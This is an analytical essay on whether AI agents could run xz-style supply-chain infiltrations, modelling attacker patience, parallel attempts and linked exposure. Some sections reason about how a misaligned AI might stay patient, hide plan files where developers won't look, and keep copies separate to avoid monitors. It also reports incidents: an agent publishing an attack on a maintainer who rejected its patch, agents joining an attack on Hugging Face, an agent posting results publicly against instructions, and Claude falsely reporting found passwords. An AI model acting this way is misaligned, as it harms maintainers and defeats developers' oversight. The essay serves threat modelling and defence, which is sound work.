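The change may have hurried the attacker. The security researcher Solar Designer (2024) tentatively suggested this in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the mailing-list discussion that Freund had started, and Cox records similar speculation by another researcher, Kevin Beaumont. The dates only partly support this. The proposal came too late to have prompted the February release, though Cox found that the systemd developers had mentioned their plans twice in late January. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to January 22, so the attacker had probably begun before seeing those mentions. A rush is more plausible in March, when Jia Tan repaired the backdoor within days and the supporting accounts pressed the distributions to take the new version.

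Even if the attacker had lost the route, Jia Tan would still have been a trusted maintainer, and with enough patience the attacker could have used that position to look for another way in. On March 20 Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In a comment that Solar Designer reproduced, systemd's creator, Lennart Poettering, also warned that another common library loads xz and can bring it into OpenSSH. Solar Designer checked a few systems without finding that connection, and thought that using it would have required a different backdoor.

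Discovery did far more damage. Within days GitHub, the site that hosted the project, had suspended the account, the distributions had withdrawn the releases, and Collin had begun checking everything Jia Tan had touched. But more than a year later, the security company Strider (2025) wrote that nobody had identified Jia Tan or the group responsible. Isosceles thinks this anonymity makes such attacks attractive, since investigators have few similar cases to compare and a failure may reveal little about who was behind it. A government that can afford to write off a million dollars would then mostly be risking wasted time if the operation collapsed at the end.

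### Whether others have gone unseen

The cost per success depends on how often such operations work, which we can't determine from one failed case. Schneier thinks others have succeeded. In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, he wonders whether a dozen or a hundred attempts to pressure maintainers might be under way, and writes that it "seems impossible" for xz to be unique.

He reasons that if defenders caught this one by luck, they must have missed others. How many they missed depends on the share they catch. If they catch one such operation in ten, we would expect one known case from about ten operations. If they catch half, we would expect one from about two. Nobody knows the real rate, but Isosceles gives a reason why it might be low. A developer who finds a planted flaw that resembles an honest mistake will probably fix it without suspecting that it was deliberate.

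There is some evidence of similar approaches. In April 2024 the heads of two foundations that support open-source projects published a warning, Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The emails urged it to update one popular project to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" and asked it to make the sender a maintainer despite little earlier involvement. The foundation gave none of the senders access. It saw a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects and alerted their leaders and CISA.

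Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to watch for strangers who ask for authority, unknown accounts that endorse them, and urgency that discourages careful review. They add that messages that make a maintainer feel guilty or inadequate may be part of an attack. Collin had received several such messages.

The emails to OpenJS are weak support for Schneier, though. The senders asked for control outright, whereas Jia Tan worked for months first, and the warning does not establish that they meant to plant anything. The emails do suggest that people try a version of the xz approach that takes much less effort, and that a foundation with security policies can reject it. But maintainers are most likely to notice such crude attempts, so the emails are little evidence of how many patient ones exist.

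No other known case has been as long and ambitious as xz, even though its discovery led developers to build tools for finding backdoors in Linux distributions. This is some evidence against Schneier's view, but weaker than it would be if planted flaws were easy to recognise. Isosceles offers an explanation that does not assume other attacks went undetected. It says attackers have had a steady supply of exploitable flaws, so they have rarely needed to spend years inside a project. The firm expects them to turn to the supply chain much more if such flaws become scarce.

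## Patience: what waiting costs an AI

People who call an AI attacker patient usually mean that it does not get tired or bored. An operation as slow as the 29 months on xz needs more than that. In the fuller sense, an attacker is patient if:

- labour costs it little while it waits;
- it values a reward in two years' time almost as much as the same reward now;
- it can keep one purpose and one identity consistent for months.

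An attacker can have some of these without the others. A spy with a secure job may be able to keep up a false identity for years, but the agency has to pay the spy's salary throughout. A chatbot that forgets each conversation when it ends is cheap to leave waiting, but it couldn't keep up a false identity from one conversation to the next.

### A model of waiting

Suppose an operation takes *T* years, costs *c* a year to run, and has a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V*. Two things shrink the prize during the wait. The discount rate, *r*, is how much less the attacker values a reward for each year of delay. The hazard rate, *h*, is roughly the chance per year that the opportunity closes, or that someone removes the attacker, before it can act. Then:

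expected value = *pV* · exp(−(*r* + *h*)*T*) − *cT*

For an operation as long as xz, *T* is about 2.4. If *r* + *h* is 0.1, the exponential factor is 0.79, so waiting reduces the prize's value to the attacker by about a fifth. If *r* + *h* is 0.7, the factor is 0.19 and the reduction is about four fifths. A hazard rate of 0.7 means only that the attacker has about an even chance of getting through each year.

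Cheap labour lowers *c* but does not change *h*. The table gives the expected value of a hypothetical operation with a $10 million prize and a 50% chance of success.

| Running cost | *r* + *h* = 0.1 | *r* + *h* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 a year | $3.45 million | $0.45 million |
| $20,000 a year | $3.89 million | $0.88 million |

Cutting labour costs to a tenth adds about $0.43 million in either column, while the higher rate costs the attacker $3 million. Labour costs matter more when the prize is small, which is another reason to expect them to affect criminals more than governments.

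Quick attacks lose much less to delay. Suppose a direct attack takes about five weeks and is as likely to succeed as a 2.4-year infiltration. Ignoring running costs, the infiltration is worth choosing only if its prize is at least 1.26 times as large when *r* + *h* is 0.1, and five times as large when *r* + *h* is 0.7.

The model treats the hazard rate as constant, but in the xz case it rose fast once the backdoor was released. For almost 28 months before that, there was very little to discover. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Red Hat's distributions began showing memory errors at the backdoor's entry point nine days after the first bad release. The systemd change followed a day later. An attacker who can choose when to wait would therefore face less risk by doing most of the waiting before planting anything.

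### The price of an agent's time

An AI agent costs almost nothing between tasks, since its operator can stop it until a maintainer replies, but a working agent costs money. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

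Agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which suggests a price of about $420 per agent workday. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average. At that price, the 250 days of patch-writing estimated for Jia Tan would cost about $105,000, half the assumed human salary. The real cost would probably be lower, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

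AI therefore has the first part of patience, at least when someone else pays for the computing power. A misaligned AI would have to earn, steal or divert computing power, and then hide its use for as long as the operation lasted.

### Holding a backdoor or a zero-day

An attacker who already has a way in must decide whether to use it now or save it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this decision using stealth, the chance that a capability will still work next year if used now, and persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if left unused. The attacker knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years, so the best policy is to set a threshold and act when the stakes reach it.

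Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the present value of a dollar next year. With stealth *S* and persistence *P*, the value *U* of holding the capability is:

*U* = *q*(*G* + *wSU*) + (1 − *q*)*wPU*

The first part covers the years when the attacker uses the capability, and the second covers the years when it waits. Solving for *U* gives:

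*U* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a fair six-sided die. They set *w* at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a 4 or better, and the capability is worth 7.69. If persistence is 0.4, the attacker should use it immediately whatever the roll, and it is worth only 4.27. Greater stealth, by contrast, favors acting sooner. With persistence held at 0.8, an attacker whose stealth is 0.1 should wait for a 3 or better, while one whose stealth is 0.8 should act every year, because using the capability doesn't shorten its life.

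Persistence is another way to express the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 0.1 corresponds to a persistence of about 0.9, and a rate of 0.7 to about 0.5.

How long a zero-day lasts depends largely on how many other people are looking for it. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. At that rate, the holder of a zero-day could wait with little risk that someone else would find it. But they also predict that with more searching, zero-days won't last as long and attackers will use them sooner. Attackers and defenders now both use AI tools to search the same code, so the old figures probably overstate how long a zero-day will last.

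A capability that needs several flaws at once is even more fragile. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on four zero-days. If each had a 90% chance of lasting another year, the chance that all four would last was 66%. Axelrod and Iliev think this fragility, along with good stealth and very high stakes, explains why Stuxnet's makers didn't wait to use it.

A planted backdoor is less exposed to rediscovery, because it exists only where the attacker put it, and a lock like the one in xz stops anyone else from using it. It can still stop working by accident, as the systemd change showed. Its stealth depends on how widely the attacker uses it. Someone who opens one server a month might keep a backdoor for years, but someone who opens a million in a week should expect to lose it. Stealth is therefore close to zero for an attacker who wants broad access. With zero stealth,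 the threshold in the die example is 4 when persistence is 0.9, but only 2 when it is 0.5. If the backdoor is likely to last, such an attacker should save it for an important occasion.

Axelrod and Iliev point out that a criminal who exploits stolen credit cards faces much the same stakes every year, and so should use a capability right away and for as long as possible. States do better to wait for a major crisis, when the stakes are far higher than in an ordinary year.

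An objection in a University of Kent blog post is that the model requires users to guess probabilities and measure things that can't be measured, such as the effect of an attack. That is a good reason to distrust any exact threshold. But the comparison between a backdoor and a zero-day depends only on the direction of each effect, which is easier to defend. A bigger limitation is that the model starts when the attacker already has the capability. It leaves out the years someone may spend getting a backdoor into place, during which a zero-day holder could already have acted.

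### How long a misaligned AI can wait

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a misaligned AI would have reason to be patient in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that such an AI would have reason to cooperate while it was weak and to turn on its developers once it was strong enough to win, which he called the treacherous turn. An AI doesn't have to act before its career ends or it grows old. If it cares about the distant future as much as about next year, its *r* is close to zero.

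*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that some misaligned AIs have much less time. It discusses AIs developed too early to have even a 1% chance of winning significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect more capable models to replace it, so waiting helps only if a successor gains power and is willing to use it for the earlier AI's aims.

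Redwood doubts that an early AI can count on a successor to advance its goals. Two misaligned AIs may well want different things, particularly if each mainly cares about itself. A successor might reward the AI that helped it, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand. The early AI could also try to train its goals into its successor, but its developers had just failed to give an AI the goals they wanted, and the early AI would have to work in secret and with less feedback than they had.

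An AI model can be replaced quickly. METR added GPT-5 to its measurements in August 2025 and four later models in the GPT-5 series by April 2026. Old models can stay in use after a new release, but if a model is used for 18 months on average, replacement alone gives it a hazard rate of about 0.67 per year, close to the worse case in the waiting model. The developer might also retrain the AI or shut it down sooner, a service might close the accounts it relies on, or a rival AI might get to the same systems first.

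These hazards mainly affect an AI acting for itself. A spy agency that begins an operation with one model can finish it with a better one. An AI that has copied itself to machines outside its developer's control would also survive replacement. But it would need computing power and accounts for the whole wait, and its newer rivals would keep improving.

A short window doesn't always lead to haste, either. In Redwood's story, the misaligned AI finds security holes in its data centre but judges that none is promising enough to justify the risk of being caught, and it never attempts a takeover. Redwood thinks an AI in that position might accept a deal to help its developers in return for money spent on its aims. It might also write insecure software for later AIs to exploit, but that would serve its aims only if those AIs shared them or repaid the favour.

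An AI that wanted to act quickly could still attack the supply chain, since hijacking a package can take only hours. The short-window argument therefore counts only against slow operations like xz.

Some safety researchers doubt that training produces such long-range aims. Developers train models on tasks that last hours or days, so a model may learn to care about nothing beyond the reward at the end of a task. Its *r* would be very large, and it would have no reason to begin a two-year infiltration unless a person told it to.

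### How long agents stay on task

Current AI is weakest at consistency, the third part of patience, although it is improving fast. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is in hours of skilled human work, so it measures how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent can run. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

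METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The xz operation took perhaps 1.6 to 2.1 person-years, or 80 to 105 work weeks. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of that length after six or seven more doublings, in about two years.

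That sum may overstate what an attacker needs. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and most of Jia Tan's roughly 500 patches were small, separate jobs. Designing the backdoor and judging when Collin trusted Jia Tan enough were much harder to split up.

The sum may also overestimate AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the AIs than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Past doublings are therefore an uncertain guide to later ones.

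Agents also do worse on real work than on tests. The Rundown AI reports that when researchers gave OpenAI's agents two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents completed 46% of them without anyone stepping in in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with estimates based on METR's tests. Its figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

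AI models are particularly weak at judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. A false contributor can get by with less judgment than this work requires, since most maintainers accept patches with ordinary bugs, as Collin did.

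Mistakes that reveal the purpose of the operation are much more serious. If each of 500 contributions had a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of completing all of them undetected would be below 1%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 61%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how such mistakes can happen. The company had built a model to run for hours, days or weeks, and found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. In one test, researchers told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public GitHub project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea. An agent hiding its purpose from a maintainer could ruin the operation with one such post.

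OpenAI then trained its model to remember instructions better, and the model stayed aligned for longer. The same training would presumably make an attacker's agent more dependable. But OpenAI paused access to the model until it had built a monitor that examines a whole run and can stop the run. If a misaligned AI is inside a company with such a monitor, a longer operation gives the monitor more to examine.

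An attacker could split an operation lasting months into many sessions, giving each new one a file with the false contributor's history, past messages and next steps. One run in a test by the UK AI Security Institute lasted 34 hours, and the xz operation lasted about 600 times as long. If several people shared the Jia Tan account, they would have needed something similar to this file. Human attackers can keep the file wherever they like, but a misaligned AI would have to store it where its developers wouldn't look. It would need the file because, as Redwood notes, an AI by default forgets a negotiation once it is over, and it would forget a plan in the same way.

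## Parallelism: what many simultaneous attempts gain and risk

An attacker who can't rely on any single infiltration attempt can start many. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 5%, a single attempt will probably fail, but 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

Few human teams could run 50 false contributors for two years. For an AI attacker, the main obstacle is cost, which a government could afford. An agent could write as many patches as Jia Tan did for the $105,000 estimated above, so 50 copies would cost about $5 million, or less if most failed attempts ended early.

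### When one discovery exposes the rest

The simple sum assumes that a failed attempt costs the others nothing. In practice investigators who discover one operation may find their way to the attacker's other operations, which is called linked exposure here. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes a given attempt, and *k* the chance that one exposure unmasks the rest. The whole campaign then survives with probability (1 − *qk*)ᴺ. If success and survival are independent, the chance of getting at least one success and keeping it is:

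[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ] × (1 − *qk*)ᴺ

The first part rises as the attacker adds attempts and the second part falls, so there is a best number:

*N* = ln[1 + ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *qk*)] / [−ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 5% and *qk* is 1%, for example because defenders expose one attempt in ten and one exposure in ten unmasks the rest. The attacker does best with about 35 attempts and succeeds 59% of the time. If *qk* is 5%, the attacker does best with 13 or 14 attempts and succeeds only 25% of the time.

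| Attempts | No linked exposure | *qk* = 1% | *qk* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 45% | 25% |
| 35 | 83% | 59% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 56% | 7% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 13% | nearly 0% |

Cheap labour lets an attacker make the best number of attempts, but it doesn't improve the odds of success at that number, which depend almost entirely on the ratio of *p* to *qk*. An attacker that halved both *p* and *qk* would need about twice as many attempts to reach the same odds. To improve its odds, it has to become more convincing or harder to trace.

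The model overstates the attacker's risk in one respect, because it treats a campaign as lost if anyone ever exposes it. An attacker who has already used its access by then loses much less.

It also leaves out the option of making attempts one at a time. An attacker who stopped at the first success would avoid the risks of any further attempts. With *qk* at 1%, it would succeed 83% of the time instead of 59%. But it would need about 17 attempts on average before it either succeeded or was unmasked, and if each took as long as xz, that would be about 40 years. So parallelism mostly saves calendar time, but it increases the risk of being unmasked. Even an AI that placed full value on distant rewards would probably lose its opportunity, or be replaced, long before 40 years had passed.

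In other respects, the model is too favorable to the attacker. It gives every attempt the same known chance of success, but 50 copies of one AI using one method may all fail for the same reason. Suppose the method works on either 10% of projects or none, and the attacker considers the two equally likely. The average chance of success is still 5%, but 50 attempts now give about a 50% chance of at least one success instead of 92%.

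Copies of one AI seem to behave alike. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that had gone wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90% of the agents active on a shared message board at the time quickly joined in, and that agents there acted on the same mistaken belief about how their test was scored. Some of this agreement came from the messages they exchanged, so it doesn't show how separated copies would behave.

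### What links one AI's operations

The size of *k* depends on what the operations have in common, which may include the code itself. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), Tihanyi, Cherif and their colleagues collected 50,000 programs written by 20 language models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. The classifiers still worked after heavy rewriting and the removal of comments. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences between four models across four programming languages.

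These signatures identify a model, though, not the person running it. Many honest developers use the same few models, so finding that two contributors' patches came from the same model is weak evidence that one attacker is behind both. The evidence would be stronger if the model were rare, such as one its developer had not released.

A more direct test is to judge whether two pieces of code share an author. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which language models did this without special training and scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to produce leads, but an investigator comparing thousands of contributors with one another would make millions of comparisons, and even a low error rate would produce far more false matches than true ones.

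Investigators have learned far more from shared infrastructure than from style. The website Assured (2026) describes an AI-assisted campaign that assessed more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries. Researchers traced its full scope because the attacker had misconfigured one server in Switzerland, exposing 1,402 files, including stolen data and attack plans. In October 2026, Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, reported finding more than 20 exposed control panels for Cairn, a system that directs AI agents to break into a chosen target. The panels showed how attackers picked victims and what the agents then did. In cases like these, *k* is close to 1.

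Use of the same tool is weaker evidence that attacks share an operator than use of the same server. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three separate attackers were using Cairn, and that Snorre found many of the exposed panels apparently belonged to legitimate security testers.

Habits and mistakes also link accounts. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* describes an attacker who proposed well over 500 malicious changes to projects on GitHub in March and April 2026, using six accounts in turn. The proposals had the same title and similar naming, the email addresses were variants of one another, and a new account sometimes started within hours of the previous one stopping. The early accounts, two of which made only 10 and 11 attempts, attracted no public attention. The last account made more than 475 in 26 hours. After a researcher publicly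 identified it, Wiz traced the campaign back three weeks to its beginning.

The case suggests that *q* rises with the pace of a campaign, which the model also ignores. It suggests too that *k* rises with the number of attempts, because each attempt gives investigators more to compare.

All of this evidence is biased towards linked exposure. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of 289 attacks, can include only attacks that somebody noticed and published. If nobody connects an attacker's six accounts, nobody can report them as linked, so the published cases probably make *k* look higher than it is for careful attackers.

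An attacker could try to lower *k* by running its operations separately, with different models, different infrastructure and no common schedule. This could greatly improve its odds. With *qk* at 5%, one linked group of 50 attempts succeeds 7% of the time. Five groups of ten would give at least one surviving success 75% of the time, if discovering one group did not expose the others.

Separation costs money and makes it harder for campaigns to learn from each other, which FastCode expected them to do. Campaigns need a channel to share lessons, and an investigator might find it. A misaligned AI would have particular trouble keeping its campaigns separate, because every copy may run on computers that its developer controls. A developer who found one copy running a campaign would presumably search the records of all the others.

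### Why xz-style attempts are not independent

An exposed operation can make others easier to detect even if nobody connects them. Freund's discovery in March 2024 gave maintainers a detailed description of how a false contributor behaves, which would have hurt any other attackers trying the same thing at the time, even if they had made no mistakes themselves.

Within weeks, Ginn and Arasaratnam warned all open-source maintainers to look out for similar takeovers. The emails that prompted the warning were recognizable partly through linked exposure, since the senders' GitHub email addresses overlapped. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a record of a government meeting on software supply chains, notes that malicious contributions have been a frequent topic ever since xz, and that participants wanted to know who was behind the software they used.

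If the alarm halved *p* from 5% to 2.5%, 50 attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success instead of 92%, leaving linked exposure aside. If *p* fell to 1%, the chance would be 39%.

A known attack can also be used to search for similar ones. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) searched 1,996 contributors to xz and 19 comparable projects for people who, like Jia Tan, had begun approving their own changes without review soon after joining. After filtering, the search returned Jia Tan and three others, who were apparently genuine. Four names are easy to check by hand, so the same search could cover many more projects. But Nealon built it around the one attacker already known, so it would miss an operation that looked different.

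### Limits that computing power does not remove

An attacker with unlimited agents still has a limited number of projects worth corrupting. Nealon's 20 projects are all connected to systemd, and 14 of them were on more than 99% of the Arch Linux installations whose users had agreed to share data. One of the others was on 1.7%. Few of the many other small, single-maintainer projects reach so many machines. With 20 prime targets and a 5% chance at each, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success, without accounting for exposure. More agents can only try less widely installed projects or approach the same maintainers again.

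The best targets may also be harder to corrupt. In the campaign that Wiz traced, fewer than 10% of attempts worked, mostly against small hobby projects, and the prominent projects that Wiz names all blocked the attack. The attacker published malicious versions of at least two packages, both maintained by the same person. The attack was crude, so a patient false contributor might do better, but *p* would probably still be lower for more valuable targets.

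Maintainers' attention is also scarce, as Collin's was. Two false contributors in the same small project would compete for its maintainer's few available hours. In different projects they would not compete with each other, but each would still compete with the AI-written contributions that everyone else now submits. Large organisations are automating the first review. Datadog uses language models to screen the nearly 10,000 changes proposed to it each week, including those from its own staff. In early 2026 this screening caught an AI agent attacking two of its public projects. A maintainer with good screening might read more newcomers' work, which would help honest contributors as well as any patient impostors who got past the screening.

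Parallelism partly gets around the limit of calendar time. Fifty infiltrations run at once take no longer than one, and the attacker needs only the quickest. Nealon found that Jia Tan took ten months to go from a first recorded change to approving a change without review, while the other three people on the list took two, seven and twenty months. If trust can come in two months, an attacker trying many projects might hope to find one where it comes that quickly.

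The quick cases are less encouraging for an attacker than they look, because the people involved had advantages that an AI posing as a stranger lacks. The person who took two months worked for a large technology company and became the main maintainer after meeting the previous one face to face. The person who took seven months had already contributed to the project for years under another email address.

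### Direct attacks in parallel

Direct exploitation can also use many agents at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first detailed account of a largely automated campaign. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

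The human operators chose the targets. Claude then surveyed several of them at once, keeping separate records for each. It also looked for flaws, wrote exploits and sorted through stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the success rate was 10% to 17%.

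The campaign still needed a lot of human work. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so operators had to check what it reported. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the system was the hardest part and that humans had done it. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the system. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that outsiders could check, and that existing tools could already do what it described.

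The campaign also illustrates linked exposure. The operators split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, but all of those tasks went through one company, which noticed the sustained activity and spent ten days finding and banning the accounts. Timing helped to identify the group. Agents can run at any hour, but their human supervisors kept office hours, so the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it so odd for Chinese spies to use a closely watched American model that she suspected they wanted to be seen.

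More recent attacks have needed less supervision. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from late September 2026. They breached about 100 companies and used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or $50 per breach. *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents compromised 395 organisations through flaws in the printer-management program PaperCut.

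The success rate against those 1,200 websites was about 8%, not far above the 5% assumed for infiltrations. But if investigators had stopped that hacker halfway through, about 50 companies would already have been breached. Stopping a set of infiltrations halfway leaves the attacker with nothing, because none of them has given access yet.

Automated attack tools often trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, according to Google analysts cited in Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). But those traces are less useful to defenders when an attack moves quickly. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's John Hultquist describes criminals who carried out a mass campaign in six hours, and he expects them to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to." Malwarebytes' *The AI agent swarm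 that attacked Hugging Face is a warning* (2026) also points out that thousands of failed steps can hide the few that matter. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July attack.

A supply-chain success can still be worth more than many such breaches. Thirty-five infiltrations at $105,000 each would cost about $3.7 million and, with *qk* at 1%, would succeed 59% of the time. At $50 per breach, the same money would pay for about 73,500 direct breaches, if that many weak targets existed. To match them on average, the one success would have to give usable access to about 125,000 organisations. A backdoor like the one in xz might have given that much access, but most corrupted components would not. Direct attacks therefore look better for an attacker who wants many victims soon. The comparison is less useful for an attacker who wants well-defended networks, which the $50 breaches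 may not include.

Conspicuous attacks may be good enough for criminals, but a misaligned AI has less to gain from parallelism on either route. If its developer would respond to any discovery by shutting down or retraining every copy, *k* is 1, and even a 5% chance of exposure per attempt would limit its infiltrations to the 25% in the table. A burst of direct attacks might succeed before anyone reacted, but the AI would then have to keep what it had gained while its developer searched for it.

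## False contributors and proof of identity

Every infiltration begins with a stranger whom a maintainer has to judge, so its chance of success depends on what maintainers accept as evidence. They usually don't know who a contributor is, so they go by reputation. Participants at the *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* contrasted this with commercial software, where customers know the vendor but can't see how the product was made, while in open source anyone can watch the work but often nobody knows who is doing it.

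### How maintainers judge strangers

A person's reputation comes from their past contributions, the people who endorse them, their conduct in discussions and how long they have been around. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 code reviewers which of ten signals make a newcomer's AI-written change credible. Of these reviewers, 82% gave heavy weight to a professional response to the first feedback, and 81% to evidence of testing. Only 23% gave heavy weight to an active GitHub profile, and 21% to a stated wish to contribute more or become a maintainer.

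This partly supports FastCode's prediction of trust within months or weeks, because reviewers care more about a newcomer's current behavior than their history. But the survey asked about reviewing a single change. Giving someone authority to publish releases is a much bigger decision, and reviewers may well want a longer record first.

Reviewers also accept changes to documentation more readily than changes to security-sensitive code. If a person had written the change and it had passed the automated tests, 85% would probably accept a documentation-only change without further explanation, but only 8% would do the same for security-sensitive code. For AI-written changes, the figures were 67% and 5%. It is therefore much easier for a newcomer to build a record of harmless work than to get a sensitive change accepted.

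### Signals that AI has made cheap

A signal helps a maintainer trust a newcomer only if honest newcomers show it more often than attackers do. Suppose, with invented figures, that one newcomer in 1,000 is an attacker, and that 80% of honest newcomers but only 20% of attackers respond well to criticism. A newcomer who responds well then has about a one in 4,000 chance of being an attacker. If AI lets 80% of attackers respond well too, the chance stays at one in 1,000. An agent that is never curt or slow might even behave better than most honest volunteers, and good manners would then be weak evidence that a newcomer is an attacker.

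A record of past contributions now takes much less work to build. In February 2026 the security company Socket reported on Kai Gritun, a GitHub account run by an AI agent. In two weeks the account opened 103 pull requests (proposed changes) across 95 repositories, and maintainers merged some of them into major projects. It planted no malicious code. The case shows that busy maintainers will accept useful patches from an account they barely know, but not that any of them would have made Kai Gritun a maintainer. The account made only about one proposal per project, while Jia Tan worked on a single project for more than two years and became indispensable to it.

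Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well to feedback is hard for someone who doesn't understand the change. This works well as a test for people who paste in AI output, but an agent that wrote the change can usually explain it too. Endorsements from strangers are easy to get, as the accounts that supported Jia Tan showed, while those from someone the maintainer has met are much harder to get. Length of service is the only signal that AI cannot speed up, although an attacker can build it up on many accounts at once.

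*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) concludes that a contributor's reputation can no longer replace evidence about a particular change, because even a well-known contributor may have submitted code that an agent wrote.

Maintainers also seem to have become less willing to accept code from newcomers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 294 popular projects in 2025 with a projection from earlier patterns. The projects merged an 18% smaller share of pull requests from one-time contributors than projected, or roughly 40% instead of 50%. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else may explain part of the fall. But if the many poor AI-written patches have made maintainers suspicious of newcomers, they have also made infiltration harder.

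### Agents that argued with maintainers

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that this task was meant for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The programmer Willison (2026) reported that it also linked to the post in the discussion, telling Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder".

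The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the agent a social experiment and denied having requested the post or read it before publication. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes part of the operator's statement, including a typical reply when the agent reported a comment: "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had given the agent a personality file with an instruction not to back down, and left it running for six days after the attack. Nobody can verify this anonymous account, though Shambaugh found it believable.

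The attack didn't get the code merged, and matplotlib's developers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. Still, about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. A maintainer who was exhausted and working alone, as Lasse Collin was, might have given in. The case is evidence that agents can put pressure on maintainers, but nothing suggests that this one was trying to plant a backdoor or do anything beyond getting its patch accepted.

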